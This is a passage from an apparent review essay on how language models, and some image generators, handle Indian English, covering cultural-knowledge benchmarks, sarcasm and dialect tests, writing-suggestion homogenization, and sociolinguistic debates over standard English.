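Tests of Indian knowledge in standard English avoid the wording problem. The largest is *SANSKRITI* (Maji, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), with 21,853 multiple-choice questions covering every Indian state and territory. GPT-4o did best of the eleven models tested. The questions draw on sources such as Wikipedia, a travel site and the *Times of India*. One group is about the folk dances of Chhattisgarh, a state in central India, and the season or ritual each belongs to. An outsider could look up these facts, and a model may have seen the source page in pretraining. Indian users are more likely to mention a festival in passing than to ask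 which state it comes from.

The regional test is closer to what people take for granted. Madhusudan and colleagues named a region in each question, as in "In South India, what is the most common gift given to new parents?", and compared the reply with the answer that local participants had agreed on. The models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were fully correct 13.4 to 20.9 percent of the time. The abstract gives these figures as accuracy, but another 61 to 75 percent of replies were partly correct, and only 11 to 18 percent were wrong. The models usually had the general idea but missed or added details. Some replies may also have been marked partly correct because they listed several common gifts where the participants had named one.

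OpenAI built a harder test, IndQA, with 261 Indian experts. It has 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English (OpenAI, *Introducing IndQA*, 2025). The experts wrote the questions and listed the points a good answer should include, and another model checks each answer against the list.

Adda247, an Indian exam-preparation site, reported the launch scores in November 2025 as 34.9 percent for GPT-5, 34.3 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 20.3 for GPT-4o. These figures understate the models' ability, because OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models had failed. This selection also puts OpenAI's models at a disadvantage against Gemini.

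GPT-5 scored about 45 percent in Hindi and did worst in Bengali and Telugu, according to Adda247. These scores do not show that it is more accurate about northern India, because each language has different questions. OpenAI warns against comparing scores across languages for this reason.

*Inspect India Evals* (2026), a paper from India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, includes a module on "Indian cultural knowledge". The module's 300 questions cover the constitution, public health, history, farm policy and state government, so they test knowledge of civics more than of customs. Sarvam-M, from the Indian company Sarvam AI, scored 60 percent, while four general-purpose models scored between 10 and 30 percent.

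The ministry concludes that models need training on Indian material, but each model answered only five questions. Sarvam-M earned at least half the points on three of them, and the weakest model did so on none. The paper reports a 0.222 probability of so large a difference by chance, while Fisher's exact test on those counts gives 0.167, both well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Llama 3.1 8B, which graded the answers, was also one of the five models tested.

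None of these tests has an American counterpart of equal difficulty. A model that gives vague answers about gifts for new parents in eastern India may give equally vague answers about them in Louisiana. The scores show large gaps in how well models answer questions about India, but they don't establish that models do better on questions about the United States.

### Explaining Indian and Australian sarcasm

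Sarcasm is a better test of what readers take for granted, because it depends on something the writer leaves unsaid. In *Nek Minit*, Singh, Srirag and Joshi (2025) suggest that Indian readers may not find "The sun is out and I am at work yay" sarcastic. This is presumably because a sunny day is nothing special in most of India.

The researchers took 150 sarcastic texts each in American, Australian and Indian English. An Australian researcher and an Indian researcher explained the sarcasm in the texts from their own countries, and the American set came with explanations. Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, had to explain each text, label it as not sarcastic, or say that it needed more context. GPT-4o compared Gemma's explanations with the human ones and scored them from 0 to 5.

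With a plain prompt, Gemma asked for more context on none of the American texts, 9 of the Australian ones and 43 of the Indian ones. Its explanations scored 4.70 for the American texts, 2.92 for the Australian and 2.62 for the Indian. The team then tried other ways of prompting it.

| Prompt | Indian: needs context | Indian: "not sarcastic" | Indian: score | Australian: needs context | Australian: "not sarcastic" | Australian: score |
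|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 43 | 18 | 2.62 | 9 | 36 | 2.92 |
| Country named | 36 | 21 | 2.78 | 10 | 30 | 3.12 |
| Web search | 4 | 18 | 3.31 | 1 | 36 | 2.99 |
| Five-step reasoning | 13 | 1 | 3.76 | 2 | 4 | 3.98 |

The web search results are the best evidence for the cultural explanation. With web search, Gemma responded to only 4 Indian texts with a request for context, and its explanations of the Indian texts improved by 0.69 points. Its explanations of the Australian texts barely improved, because its usual mistake there was to interpret them literally, which web search doesn't fix. Gemma's difficulty with the Indian texts therefore seems to have come partly from lacking facts.

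But the last row points the other way. The five-step prompt told Gemma to work out the situation, separate real from pretended attitudes, and check its first guess. It provided no facts about India, yet it cut the requests for context from 43 to 13 and raised the explanation score more than searching did. Gemma may already have had much of the information it needed but not used it. The prompt may also have just made Gemma more likely to label texts sarcastic, and every text in the test was sarcastic.

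The Indian texts are also shorter, averaging 14 words against 48 for the Australian ones, so Gemma had much less context for the Indian jokes, whatever it knew about India. And because the Indian texts are both written in Indian English and about Indian matters, the test can't separate the effect of dialect from that of culture.

### Crossing wording with content

Researchers could separate the effects of dialect and culture by varying wording and content independently and testing models on all four combinations. Existing tests cover all four, but the questions in one combination are mostly unrelated to those in the others.

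| | American content | Indian content |
|---|---|---|
| **American wording** | Ordinary benchmarks; the American word games | The knowledge tests of Madhusudan and colleagues, Maji and colleagues and *Inspect India Evals*; the English questions from OpenAI; the Indian word games after GPT-4 removed the dialect |
| **Indian wording** | The rewritten benchmarks of Pan and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues; the American word games with added Indian grammar | The original Indian word games; the Indian sarcasm of Singh and colleagues |

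The word-guessing study is the only one here with a set of dialogues in every cell. Let s(w, c) be a model's accuracy with wording w and content c, each either American (A) or Indian (I). Then

wording effect = s(A, A) − s(I, A)

content effect = s(A, A) − s(A, I)

gap = s(A, A) − s(I, I) = wording effect + content effect + interaction

The interaction is the combined effect minus the sum of the two separate effects. It is negative when the two difficulties overlap. For example, if a dialogue is already too vague for the model to answer correctly, unfamiliar grammar can't make its answer worse. The figures below are in percentage points and come from the accuracy scores that Srirag and colleagues published for models without fine-tuning.

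| Version | Model | Gap | Wording effect | Content effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free prediction | GPT-4 | 22.2 | 7.8 | 22.0 | −7.6 |
| Free prediction | GPT-3.5 | 18.3 | 12.7 | 13.0 | −7.4 |
| Free prediction | Llama 3 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 14.7 | −4.5 |
| Selection | GPT-4 | 6.3 | 4.4 | 1.7 | +0.2 |
| Selection | GPT-3.5 | 3.3 | 19.2 | −6.5 | −9.4 |
| Selection | Llama 3 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 7.2 | −5.3 |

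In free prediction, the content effect is larger than the wording effect for all three models, though only slightly for GPT-3.5. This seems to favor the cultural explanation, but "content" here means everything a rewrite leaves in place, including long dialogues and vague clues as well as references to India.

The selection scores suggest that vague clues explain more of GPT-4's content effect than missing knowledge of India does. When GPT-4 could choose from a list of possible answers, the effect fell from 22.0 points to 1.7. A list helps a model that can't decide between several good answers, but it should help much less if the model has never heard of *idli*. Llama 3 kept about half of its content effect, so it may have had more trouble with the Indian references.

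The faults in the altered dialogues also affect these figures. The margins of error are roughly 8 to 11 points, so the smaller effects could be zero.

A better version would have Indian writers ask about things that matter to them in their own English. An editor who knows both countries could then put each question into Standard American English without changing its facts. Americans could write a second set, which Indian editors would put into Indian English. Each question would then appear in both dialects, making it easy to isolate the effect of wording.

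Cultural content is harder to compare, because a question about Pongal may be easier or more difficult than one about Thanksgiving. Readers from both countries would have to answer the questions too, so that researchers could compare each model with people who know the subject. Some questions would also apply to both countries. Excluding race, which they dropped, Tomar and colleagues could use 164 of 200 American stereotype templates in India unchanged.

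### When a model suggests the words

A model can understand an Indian user well and still steer that user toward American habits. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested this with 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had all lived in one country their whole lives. Each wrote four short texts in English: one about a favorite food, one about a favorite public figure, one about a favorite festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks of leave.

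Randomly chosen participants, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. A phrase of up to ten words appeared in gray after a short pause, and the writer could press Tab to accept it. The instructions to GPT-4o did not mention any country.

GPT-4o's suggestions were Western by default. Its first suggestion for a favorite food was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival was always Christmas. In a preliminary check, though, it offered Indian suggestions once the writer's own text gave some Indian context. The problem therefore seems to be a wrong default assumption about who was writing, more than a lack of information about India.

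The team measured how alike the essays were with the same kind of similarity score as the word-guessing study, here with a maximum of 1. The average score between Indian and American essays on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. The team also trained a simple classifier to tell which country a writer came from. It was right 90.6 percent of the time on essays written without suggestions and 83.5 percent of the time on those written with them.

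The classifier's accuracy changed most on the leave email, falling from 82.9 to 60 percent. Since 36 of the 65 people who saw suggestions were Indian, always guessing "Indian" would have scored 55 percent, so the classifier could barely tell the two countries' emails apart. An email to a boss mentions no festival or dish, so the suggestions seem to have changed tone and phrasing too. The classifier could still have picked up content, such as a cousin's wedding as the reason for leave.

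Agarwal and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o had simply corrected the Indians' grammar. A grammar checker found somewhat fewer errors in both groups' AI-assisted essays, and the drop was no larger for the Indians. But a grammar checker may not detect the loss of legitimate Indian phrasing, so this doesn't show that dialect survived.

Some convergence was inevitable, because GPT-4o had written about 53 percent of the text in the Indian essays and 42 percent in the American ones. The researchers therefore compared essays Indians wrote with suggestions to essays Americans wrote without them, and then the reverse. The Indians moved toward the Americans' unaided style by 0.22 standard deviations, and the Americans toward the Indians' by 0.12. Both shifts are small, and they are less certain than the significance tests suggest, because the tests treat every pair of essays as independent. The 2,784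 pairs of unaided essays, for example, come from only 53 people.

The loss is easier to see in the essays. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, lighting earthen lamps and honoring cows. Another, who wrote with suggestions, described lights, sweets, family gatherings and a time of "happiness and warmth". Nothing in the second essay is false, but it is so general that with a few changes it could describe Christmas.

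The abstract also reports that the suggestions made Americans more efficient than Indians, but this is true only per suggestion accepted. With the suggestions, Indians finished 35 percent faster and Americans 30 percent faster, a difference that was not statistically significant, but Indians accepted more suggestions.

GPT-4o could do all this and still get a perfect score on a dialect benchmark, because the harm came from what it offered, not from misreading anyone.

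### Can a score measure culture?

Critics of the proxy approach see this kind of blind spot as a reason to stop testing culture as a separate subject. In *Culture is Everywhere*, Oh, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue that every part of an evaluation contains cultural assumptions, from the choice of task to the definition of a good answer. They object to tests in which "language often serves as a flat proxy for a culture" and to questionnaires that reduce culture to trivia.

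Their examples concern ordinary tasks. A Korean employee writing to a superior often begins with a remark about the season, but an English email-writing benchmark would give no credit for it. Raters in China and Japan tend to choose the middle of a scale where Americans readily give high scores, so the same rating can mean different things. The researchers also cite a finding that 28 percent of the questions in MMLU, a supposedly neutral exam, require culturally sensitive knowledge.

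If they are right, none of the cells in the four-cell design is neutral. When Pan and colleagues put Indian grammar into MMLU questions, they measured how models handle an Indian asking partly American questions, which Indians may not ask. The same objection applies to the word game, since nobody had asked Indian users whether they needed a model to guess words.

Adilazuarda and colleagues reply that culture is too abstract to measure directly, so researchers have to measure something concrete that goes with it. They call this a "wholly sensible strategy". They concede that comparing everyone with the West is sociologically problematic, since Western countries have many cultures of their own. But the comparison has let researchers show, with numbers that developers can check, that models usually do worse outside the West. Developers can act on a 22-point gap more easily than on the claim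 that culture is everywhere.

The two sides partly agree. Adilazuarda and colleagues also say that benchmarks are not enough and want more studies of people using models in a particular place, while Oh, Cha and colleagues accept measurement but want the people a system serves to help choose the tasks and standards. They still disagree about how much a score on a proxy is worth in the meantime. That depends on whether anyone has checked the proxy against what it stands for, and for dialect that check is missing. None of these studies measured how often Indian English text contains references that a model must know about India to understand.

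The writing experiment partly meets the critics' demands. Agarwal and colleagues observed people doing an everyday task and still obtained quantitative results. But they sorted participants by country, and they acknowledge that treating India as a single culture may itself help erase the smaller cultures within it.

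## The social explanation: whose English counts as standard

Most of the web pages and nearly all of the exam questions that shape a language model are in American English, and GPT-4o suggests American usage by default. Sociolinguists argue that both facts arise because institutions with money and prestige treat one variety as proper English, and the people who build models follow them. This account explains some things that page counts cannot, such as why raters judge the same text differently once they know whose dialect it is in. But for Indian English, nobody has separated the effect of prestige from the effect of frequency, and the account is loose enough to fit almost any result.

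### The standard as an idea

The British linguists James and Lesley Milroy described standard language ideology in *Authority in Language* (1985). In their view, a standard language is an idea in people's minds, a set of norms that actual usage matches more or less closely and that nobody follows completely. An American who writes "Who did you give it to?" breaks a rule long found in style guides, but readers don't conclude that the writer can't speak English.

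Milroy (2001), in *Language ideologies and the consequences of standardization*, defined standardization as "the imposition of uniformity upon a class of objects", a definition that covers manufactured goods as well as language. Milroy (2007) grants that legal, commercial and official documents need uniformity, and compares the spread of standard languages to the spread of standard weights and measures, which accompanied the growth of trade. Standard language ideology leads people to conclude that the form convenient for contracts is also the correct one and that anyone who speaks differently is making mistakes, and most of them regard this as common sense.

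In the 1990s the American linguist Rosina Lippi-Green argued that schools, the media, employers and courts keep the belief alive, and that they take the speech of the educated upper middle class as their model. She wrote mainly about accent, but her reasoning also applies to text. Curzan, Queen and colleagues (2023), in *Language Standardization & Linguistic Subordination*, argue that the harm occurs when judgments about language become judgments about people. For example, a manager in Chicago might read "please do the needful", a routine phrase in Indian offices, and decide that the writer is poorly educated.

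### Kachru's three circles

Braj Kachru, a linguist from Kashmir who taught at the University of Illinois, applied a similar idea to whole countries in 1985. He sorted them into three circles by how English arrived and what people do with it:

- The inner circle includes the United States, Britain and Australia, where most people grow up speaking English. Kachru called these countries norm-providing.
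- The outer circle includes India, Nigeria and Singapore, where English came with colonial rule and stayed on in courts, schools and government. These countries are norm-developing.
- The expanding circle includes China, Japan and Egypt, where people learn English as a foreign language. These countries are norm-dependent, because they take their rules from elsewhere.

Later versions of the scheme list India among the countries that provide norms. This change affects how to describe a model's mistakes. The sentence "the children are outside, isn't it?" is a failed attempt at the American tag if India only borrows its norms, but it is correct if India has its own. In that case, a model that treats it as an error has applied the wrong rule.

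The circles are a rough tool because they classify countries instead of speakers. An Indian who grew up speaking English at home belongs to the same circle as a villager who has just started learning it.

### Quirk against Kachru

The British grammarian Randolph Quirk attacked the idea of new norms in a 1988 lecture to language teachers in Japan. In his own summary in *Language varieties and standard language* (1989), he called it "dangerously mistaken" to treat learners' errors as evidence of new varieties of English, particularly where this leads teachers to abandon Standard English as a model. He argued that abandoning it would deny learners access to international communication.

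In one of his examples, Quirk remarked that teachers in India pass on local departures from the standard, such as "You are knowing my father, isn't it?" Fixed tags like "isn't it" are common in Indian speech, but forms like "are knowing" are rare, so that half of the example is closer to a stereotype than to what Indian teachers usually say.

The magazine *English Today* reprinted the lecture in January 1990 and published Kachru's reply, "Liberation Linguistics and the Quirk Concern", a year later. Quirk then responded in a letter, according to the editorial *Invited into every school and home*. Kachru called Quirk's position "deficit linguistics" because it treats the English of Asia and Africa as an unfinished version of British English. He argued that Indians use English mostly with other Indians, so a British listener's reaction is the wrong test of whether it works. Quirk wanted non-native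 teachers to stay in constant touch with native English, which Kachru thought unrealistic because India could hardly arrange it for all of its schools.

Quirk and Kachru disagreed about what makes something an error. Quirk thought a departure from Standard English remains an error however many people share it, unless the country has its own accepted grammars and dictionaries for teachers to consult. Kachru thought a regular pattern among educated speakers was enough, and that the grammars and dictionaries could come later. A beginner's slip is an error by both criteria, but the fixed tag "isn't it?" is an error only by Quirk's.

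Quirk's audience also made the disagreement look larger than it was. He was addressing teachers in Japan, which Kachru himself described as dependent on outside norms. Their actual disagreement was about countries like India.

### What Indians think of their own English

Studies of Indian attitudes support parts of both positions. In a survey that Kachru published in 1976, about two thirds of Indian graduate students named British English as the best model, and fewer than a quarter named Indian English. Holt and colleagues summarize later research in which many speakers associate British or American grammar with higher social status and local grammar with solidarity, the sense of belonging to the same group. A lawyer in Pune can therefore write "isn't it" to a cousin and remove it from a brief without being inconsistent.

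It is less clear whether the balance is shifting. Holt and colleagues cite Sahgal (1991) and Sharma (2023) as finding that Indians increasingly prefer features of Indian English and regard them as more formal than American ones. They cite Hohenthal (2003) and Bernaisch and Koch (2016) as finding that British and American English still signal higher status. The oldest and newest of these four studies both report growing acceptance of Indian English, so the findings do not form a trend over time. Differences in the respondents and questions could explain the disagreement as easily as a change in attitudes could. The findings also may not conflict, since someone can prefer to speak Indian English and still think that British English has higher status.

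These attitudes complicate the obvious remedy of hiring Indians to judge a model's answers. If Indian raters associate local grammar with informality, they may mark it down in an assistant's reply, as American raters would. In the DialectLLM study, Indian readers rarely preferred assistant replies with fuller dialect. That could reflect an ideology learned at school or a sensible view that software should not imitate a friend, and we can't tell which from the preference alone.

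### How a norm gets into a model

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, ask which linguistic norms language systems follow and where in development people make the choices that lead to those norms. They point to developers' general assumptions, the task definition, data collection and labeling, and evaluation. For Indian English, four of these choices are easy to trace.

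The first is the benchmark. A team gets public credit for better English when its model's MMLU score rises, but the test contains no Indian English, so getting better at reading it earns no such credit. Convenience explains part of this, since American exam questions were easy to collect. But India's civil service exam also has a multiple-choice paper in English with official answers, and developers rarely include it in the scores they announce.

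Quality filters are weaker evidence for the social explanation. Developers define a page's "quality" by its resemblance to a reference such as Wikipedia, which seems to build a standard language ideology into the software. Blodgett and colleagues suggest that "good" language may mean language that existing systems handle easily, and they note that researchers often call other usage "noisy text" and try to normalize it. Yet most of the quality filters that Lucy and colleagues tested did not score Asian pages lower than comparable American pages. Most of those pages belonged to organizations, whose writers probably stay close to the standard, so the result may show only that the filters do not penalize Asian writers who conform to it. The result does not support the claim that quality filters remove Indian English.

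The labels that people attach to text provide better evidence. Blodgett and colleagues describe an experiment by Sap and colleagues (2019), who asked people to mark offensive tweets. Raters who were first told that a tweet might be in a different dialect were significantly less likely to call tweets with features of African American English offensive. The tweets were the same, so the difference came from what the raters believed about whose English they were reading. A model trained on labels from the raters who weren't told would learn to treat the dialect as a sign of offense. African American English faces a particular history of racism in the United States, and the survey by Blodgett and colleagues includes no comparable test of Indian English. Researchers could easily run one by showing raters the same reply with and without a note that the writer is Indian.

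Finally, product teams choose a default English. Nayeem and Rafiei observe that ChatGPT and Claude offer "English (US)" as a primary English setting. A product team could easily change this default, and no shortage of Indian text forces the choice. The setting is also a poor guess for the more than 100 million people in India who use ChatGPT every week. Its practical effect may be small, though, because a menu label doesn't necessarily change how the model processes a message.

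Commercial value, as well as prestige, influences these choices. Blodgett and colleagues repeat a story from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin about an Apple employee who worked on speech recognition for Siri in Australian, Singaporean and Indian English. When the employee asked about African American English, the boss replied that Apple's products were for "the premium market". In this story, Apple favors Indian English over African American English, which would follow from a company's view of who its customers are but not from a single ranking by prestige with Standard American English at the top.

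### Who is harmed, and how

Blodgett and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on bias in language systems and found that many never explained why the behavior they measured was harmful. Thirty-two percent of the papers had no apparent ethical motivation and often discussed only system performance. Thirty papers cited unfair allocation of things like jobs or credit as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

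Their request is that researchers say what is harmful, to whom and why. The 22-point gap in the word-guessing game does not answer this, since nobody is worse off because GPT-4 failed to guess *fisherman*. It could be a sign of three different harms to Indian users:

| Harm | Example | What a researcher would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Worse service | A student in Hyderabad has to rephrase a question before the assistant understands it | Errors and repeated attempts on real requests |
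| Unfair allocation | A hiring program ranks an application lower because it contains "do the needful" | Rankings of identical applications in two dialects |
| Unfavorable representation | A writing tool marks *prepone* as a mistake | How often the tool "corrects" established Indian usage |

A model could do well on the first and badly on the other two. For example, it might understand *prepone* and still replace it. So far, the evidence on Indian English mostly concerns the first row, and that evidence consists of test scores rather than users' requests.

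### Would balanced data be enough?

Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024), in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, use sociolinguistics to defend a version of the data explanation. They define a variety of language as a population of texts distinguished by who produced them, in what setting and when. A training corpus is a sample from such a population, so every model is a model of some variety, even if its makers never chose one. A model trained only on American English would probably misread the British *boot*, meaning a car's trunk. The researchers propose training models, or training them further, on a corpus that represents each major dialect and setting properly.

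This proposal is clear and practical, but it doesn't settle what "properly" means. Suppose a corpus contains only American and Indian English. If shares follow the number of speakers, with 300 million in the United States and 129 million in India, Indian English should make up 30 percent. If they follow the websites that Lucy and colleagues counted, it should make up 10 percent. Defining a variety as a population of texts seems to favor counting texts, and a representative sample of English websites would then be mostly American. But Grieve and colleagues count conversations as texts too, and nobody knows how much English Indians speak in a day.

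Grieve and colleagues also accept that a balanced corpus would not remove every problem. English includes racist texts, so a model trained on a fair sample could still produce them. The researchers suggest giving extra weight to some varieties, such as those of disadvantaged groups. A balanced corpus could also pass on standard language ideology, because Indian text includes schoolbooks and newspaper columns that tell readers to avoid Indianisms. More Indian pages would give a model more examples of *prepone*, but also more advice against using it.

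Blodgett and colleagues go further and argue that technical fixes will "necessarily be incomplete" while the underlying social conditions remain. This may be true, but an incomplete fix can still do most of the work. To learn how much remains, one has to find cases where the social account and the data account predict different results:

| Test | If frequency is the cause | If prestige is also a cause | Result so far |
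|---|---|---|---|
| Train on equal amounts of American and Indian English | The gap closes in understanding and in judgments of quality | Understanding improves, but the model still rates American English as better | Nobody has trained such a model |
| Compare British and Indian forms that are equally rare | The model penalizes both equally | The model rates the Indian forms lower | Untested |
| Tell raters about the writer's dialect | Ratings stay the same | Ratings change | Ratings changed for African American English |

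The British comparison is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the social account. British English has high prestige in India and elsewhere, yet all ten models that Nayeem and Rafiei tested assigned lower probability to British spellings than to American ones. These probabilities seem to follow the counts in the training text, regardless of the variety's prestige. A defender of the social account could plausibly reply that only prestige within the American companies that build most of the models matters. But if the defender can choose whose prestige counts after seeing the result, no result could contradict the theory.

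The social explanation works better where models judge people. In a 2024 study that Joshi and colleagues cite, Hofmann and colleagues found that a person's use of African American English can change a model's predictions about their job prospects or criminality. Larger models found the dialect easier to predict but were no less prejudiced against its speakers. The social explanation predicts this gap between understanding and judgment. The same may not hold for Indian English, whose speakers face different stereotypes. The prejudice could also still come from the training text, since a model can learn a stereotype from text about a group as well as from text by it.

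The claim that prestige underlies all the other causes is the hardest part of the social explanation to assess. Wealth and power surely help explain why Americans have more websites than Indians. But a developer who wants to fix how a model reads *lakh* needs examples of *lakh*, whatever made them scarce. The social explanation is most useful when the developer already has the data and still has to decide which answer is better.

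### A standard for a world audience

Many Indians would object to treating the standard mainly as an instrument of power. An exporter in Surat needs English that buyers in Brazil and Germany can read, and a student applying to a foreign university has a similar need. Quirk wrote in *More than just talking proper*, a 1993 newspaper article, that teachers equip children to join a vast community for whom Standard English is "their most precious bond". He quoted with approval the 1988 Kingman Report, from a British government inquiry into English teaching, which held that a command of Standard English increases individual freedom. On this view, a model that nudges Indian writers toward the standard helps them.

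Kachru's reply that most English in India is used between Indians limits this argument but doesn't defeat it. The exporter's letters are a small share of Indian English, but the exporter's income may depend on them. Curzan and colleagues' point about judgments raises a different problem. Teaching one applicant the standard protects that applicant from a prejudiced reader, but the next applicant still faces the same prejudice.

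A language model also differs from the classroom Quirk had in mind, where a teacher with limited hours has to choose which English pupils learn to write. A model can read Indian English accurately and still write a letter in Standard English when the exporter asks for one, so Quirk's argument gives no reason to accept a model that misunderstands Indian English. The argument is still relevant to what a writing tool should suggest when the user hasn't said who the reader is, because the tool has to follow some norm.

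Even then, the argument does not favor American English in particular, because Quirk was defending a standard that educated writers in Britain and the United States largely share. A student in Delhi who writes *colour* already follows that standard, and a tool that changes the word to *color* does not make the essay understandable to more people.

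## Does the gap close as models improve?

Whether the gap closes in newer models depends on its cause. Each generation trains on more text, so the amount of Indian English in that text grows even if its share stays the same. If a shortage of examples causes the gap, this growth should shrink it without any targeted effort. If social norms cause it, a better model could understand Indian users perfectly and still default to American English. If missing cultural knowledge causes it, the gap may close only partly, because more text adds facts about India but perhaps not the assumptions that people rarely write down.

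Whether the gap closes has so far depended on the task. The vocabulary gap had nearly vanished in the best models by 2024. On questions with factual answers, the gap is a few points and is not clearly shrinking. Models from 2024 and 2025 still did worse on sentiment and sarcasm in Indian English, and newer models have not been run on those tests. Nobody has measured the gap in long tasks that an AI agent carries out alone.

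### Indian words

In 2024, Holt and colleagues turned their 1,041 terms from Wiktionary into a multiple-choice test. Each question gave a term, its part of speech, and four definitions, three of which belonged to other terms picked at random. For comparison, they wrote the same kind of question for 1,041 terms that Wiktionary does not assign to any region.

Fifteen open models scored above 60 percent on the comparison terms, where guessing would give 25 percent. Fourteen did significantly worse on the Indian terms. Four of the six commercial models did too, but GPT-4 Turbo got more than 90 percent of the Indian terms right, and GPT-4 got about 94.5 percent right, with 57 errors. Sixteen of those errors were on terms that rarely appear online outside historical documents, and others were on slurs, unusual spellings, and farming and legal vocabulary. Many people in Delhi would probably also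 get some of these terms wrong.

Across all the models, scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.98, which Holt and colleagues took as a sign that general improvement also helps with Indian words. It does, but the correlation doesn't show that the gap shrinks, because it would be a perfect 1 even if every model scored exactly ten points lower on the Indian terms. GPT-4's score is better evidence, since it is high enough that any gap must be small.

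The test is also fairly easy because a model only has to tell the right definition from three unrelated ones chosen at random. A model that confused *prepone* with *postpone* would probably still pick the right answer, since it would be the only option about moving a meeting.

GPT-4's good score makes it harder to blame vocabulary for its results in the word-guessing game. In the same year, a version of GPT-4 Turbo did 22 points worse on the Indian games than on the American ones. The strongest of the three models in that study had the widest gap in free prediction, but one would expect it to have the narrowest if general ability closed the gap.

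### Indian grammar

The grammar test measures what a model expects to read. It uses minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in one feature, and checks which sentence of each pair the model finds more probable. An invented example shows the method:

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| American | My brother is working in Pune. |
| Indian | My brother is working in Pune only. |
| Neither | My brother is a-working in Pune. |

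The third sentence has a feature of Appalachian English. Holt and colleagues used Multi-VALUE to build sentences of this kind, with features that eWAVE lists as absent from both Indian and Pakistani English. A sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

The model passes the American control if it gives the American sentence a higher probability than the third sentence, and passes the Indian test if it does the same for the Indian sentence. Both comparisons use the same third sentence, so any difference in score comes from the Indian feature.

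The 110 such sets were built from the example pairs that Demszky and colleagues had written. Every model was nearly perfect on the control but did significantly worse on the Indian sentences. The best score on those was 89 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and came from the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA.

Holt and colleagues concluded that making models larger is unlikely to fix this. LLaMA 65B did better than the only two larger models they tested. They could not run the grammar test on GPT-4, the model that came closest to closing the vocabulary gap, because its interface does not give the probabilities the test needs.

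Does a low probability show ignorance, or only a correct sense that a form is rare? The prompt helps to answer this, because it introduced every sentence as "an example of acceptable Indian English". A model with a good sense of frequency should use that clue. Suppose the Indian form turns up in 1 of every 100 suitable sentences in Indian English and 1 of every 10,000 in general web text. Suppose the third form never turns up in Indian English but does in 1 of every 1,000 sentences in general text. Let w be the weight that the model puts on the text really being Indian. The Indian sentence is more probable if

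0.01w + 0.0001(1 − w) > 0.001(1 − w)

This holds whenever w is above about 8 percent, so a model that gave the label even a little weight would pass, although the Indian form is rarer in general text. Failure therefore suggests that the model either hasn't connected the form with India or gave the label very little weight, since rarity alone doesn't explain it well.

A model can correctly interpret a sentence to which it assigns low probability, so failure isn't evidence of misunderstanding. Holt and colleagues also point out that many language tasks don't require a close reading of syntax.

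More capable models do find it easier to connect a form with India. Oh and colleagues gave 17 models dialogues in nine national varieties of English and asked them to name the variety. Claude Opus 4.1 was right about 70 percent of the time and the much smaller Qwen3 8B about 32 percent. Accuracy rose with model size and when models could reason before answering. The models often mistook Indian dialogues for British ones, which is understandable because both varieties use spellings like *colour* and words like *lift*. If newer models recognize Indian English better, they might also do better on the minimal pairs, but nobody seems to have checked.

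### Drawing a brinjal

Vocabulary mistakes are easier to see in image generators, because anyone can check whether the picture is right. *DialectGen* (Zhou, An et al., 2025) tested 17 image and video models on pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as *eggplant* and the Indian *brinjal*. Two speakers of the dialect had to agree that the prompts meant the same thing and that the dialect version was not ambiguous. The researchers also dropped words with no American equivalent, so the test measures wording rather than culture.

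A scoring program rated how well each picture matched the American prompt, and its ratings agreed closely with people's. The drop is then

drop = (score with the American word − score with the dialect word) / score with the American word

The table gives the drop in percent for some of the image models, ordered by release within each family. Short prompts had about six words or fewer, and detailed ones had nine or more.

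| Model | Indian, short | Indian, detailed | British, short | British, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 41.3 | 29.2 | 9.6 | 4.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 38.7 | 30.1 | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 41.9 | 31.8 | 9.7 | 7.0 |
| DALL-E 2 | 47.2 | 32.8 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| DALL-E 3 | 31.9 | 18.9 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| gpt-image-1 | 26.5 | 16.0 | 5.2 | 4.5 |

Between OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and gpt-image-1, the Indian drop fell by almost half on short prompts and by just over half on detailed ones. It didn't shrink at all across versions of Stable Diffusion, although their pictures got much better. Across all the models, the Indian drop ranged from 23 to 55 percent on short prompts and from 16 to 43 percent on detailed ones.

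The likely reason is that image models have a separate text encoder, which processes the prompt, and developers usually leave it unchanged while they improve the part that generates the image. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that the text encoder was the problem. They retrained only that part of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on dialect prompts, and the model's score on Indian English prompts rose from 50 to 80, about the same as its average on American ones.

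Translating the prompts into American English first helped less. The Indian score rose from 50 to 53 with Llama 3's translations and to 60 with GPT-5's. GPT-5 clearly interpreted Indian words better, but the score was still well below the American score of about 78.

This is good evidence for the data explanation. British words are also foreign to American English, but they are far more common in training data and caused a much smaller drop. Zhou and colleagues report that a word's frequency in the training data correlates with the size of the drop. Results improved when the part of the system that processes text had information about the particular words, which better image quality did not provide.

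### Questions with factual answers

The gap on exam questions was small to begin with. When Pan and colleagues used rules to convert the questions into Indian English, scores usually fell by one to four points, and the strongest of the three models did not consistently lose less than the others. The *Trans-EnV* results also provide only weak evidence that reasoning makes models more robust.

*Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) does test a 2026 model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. It gave the model the same requests in standard English and in four other varieties, including Indian English. In the first of three benchmarks, a search program picked five messages from an employee's inbox in the Enron email archive, and the model had to use them to answer a question. Multi-VALUE produced the Indian English versions of the requests, and another model checked that each still asked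 for the same information.

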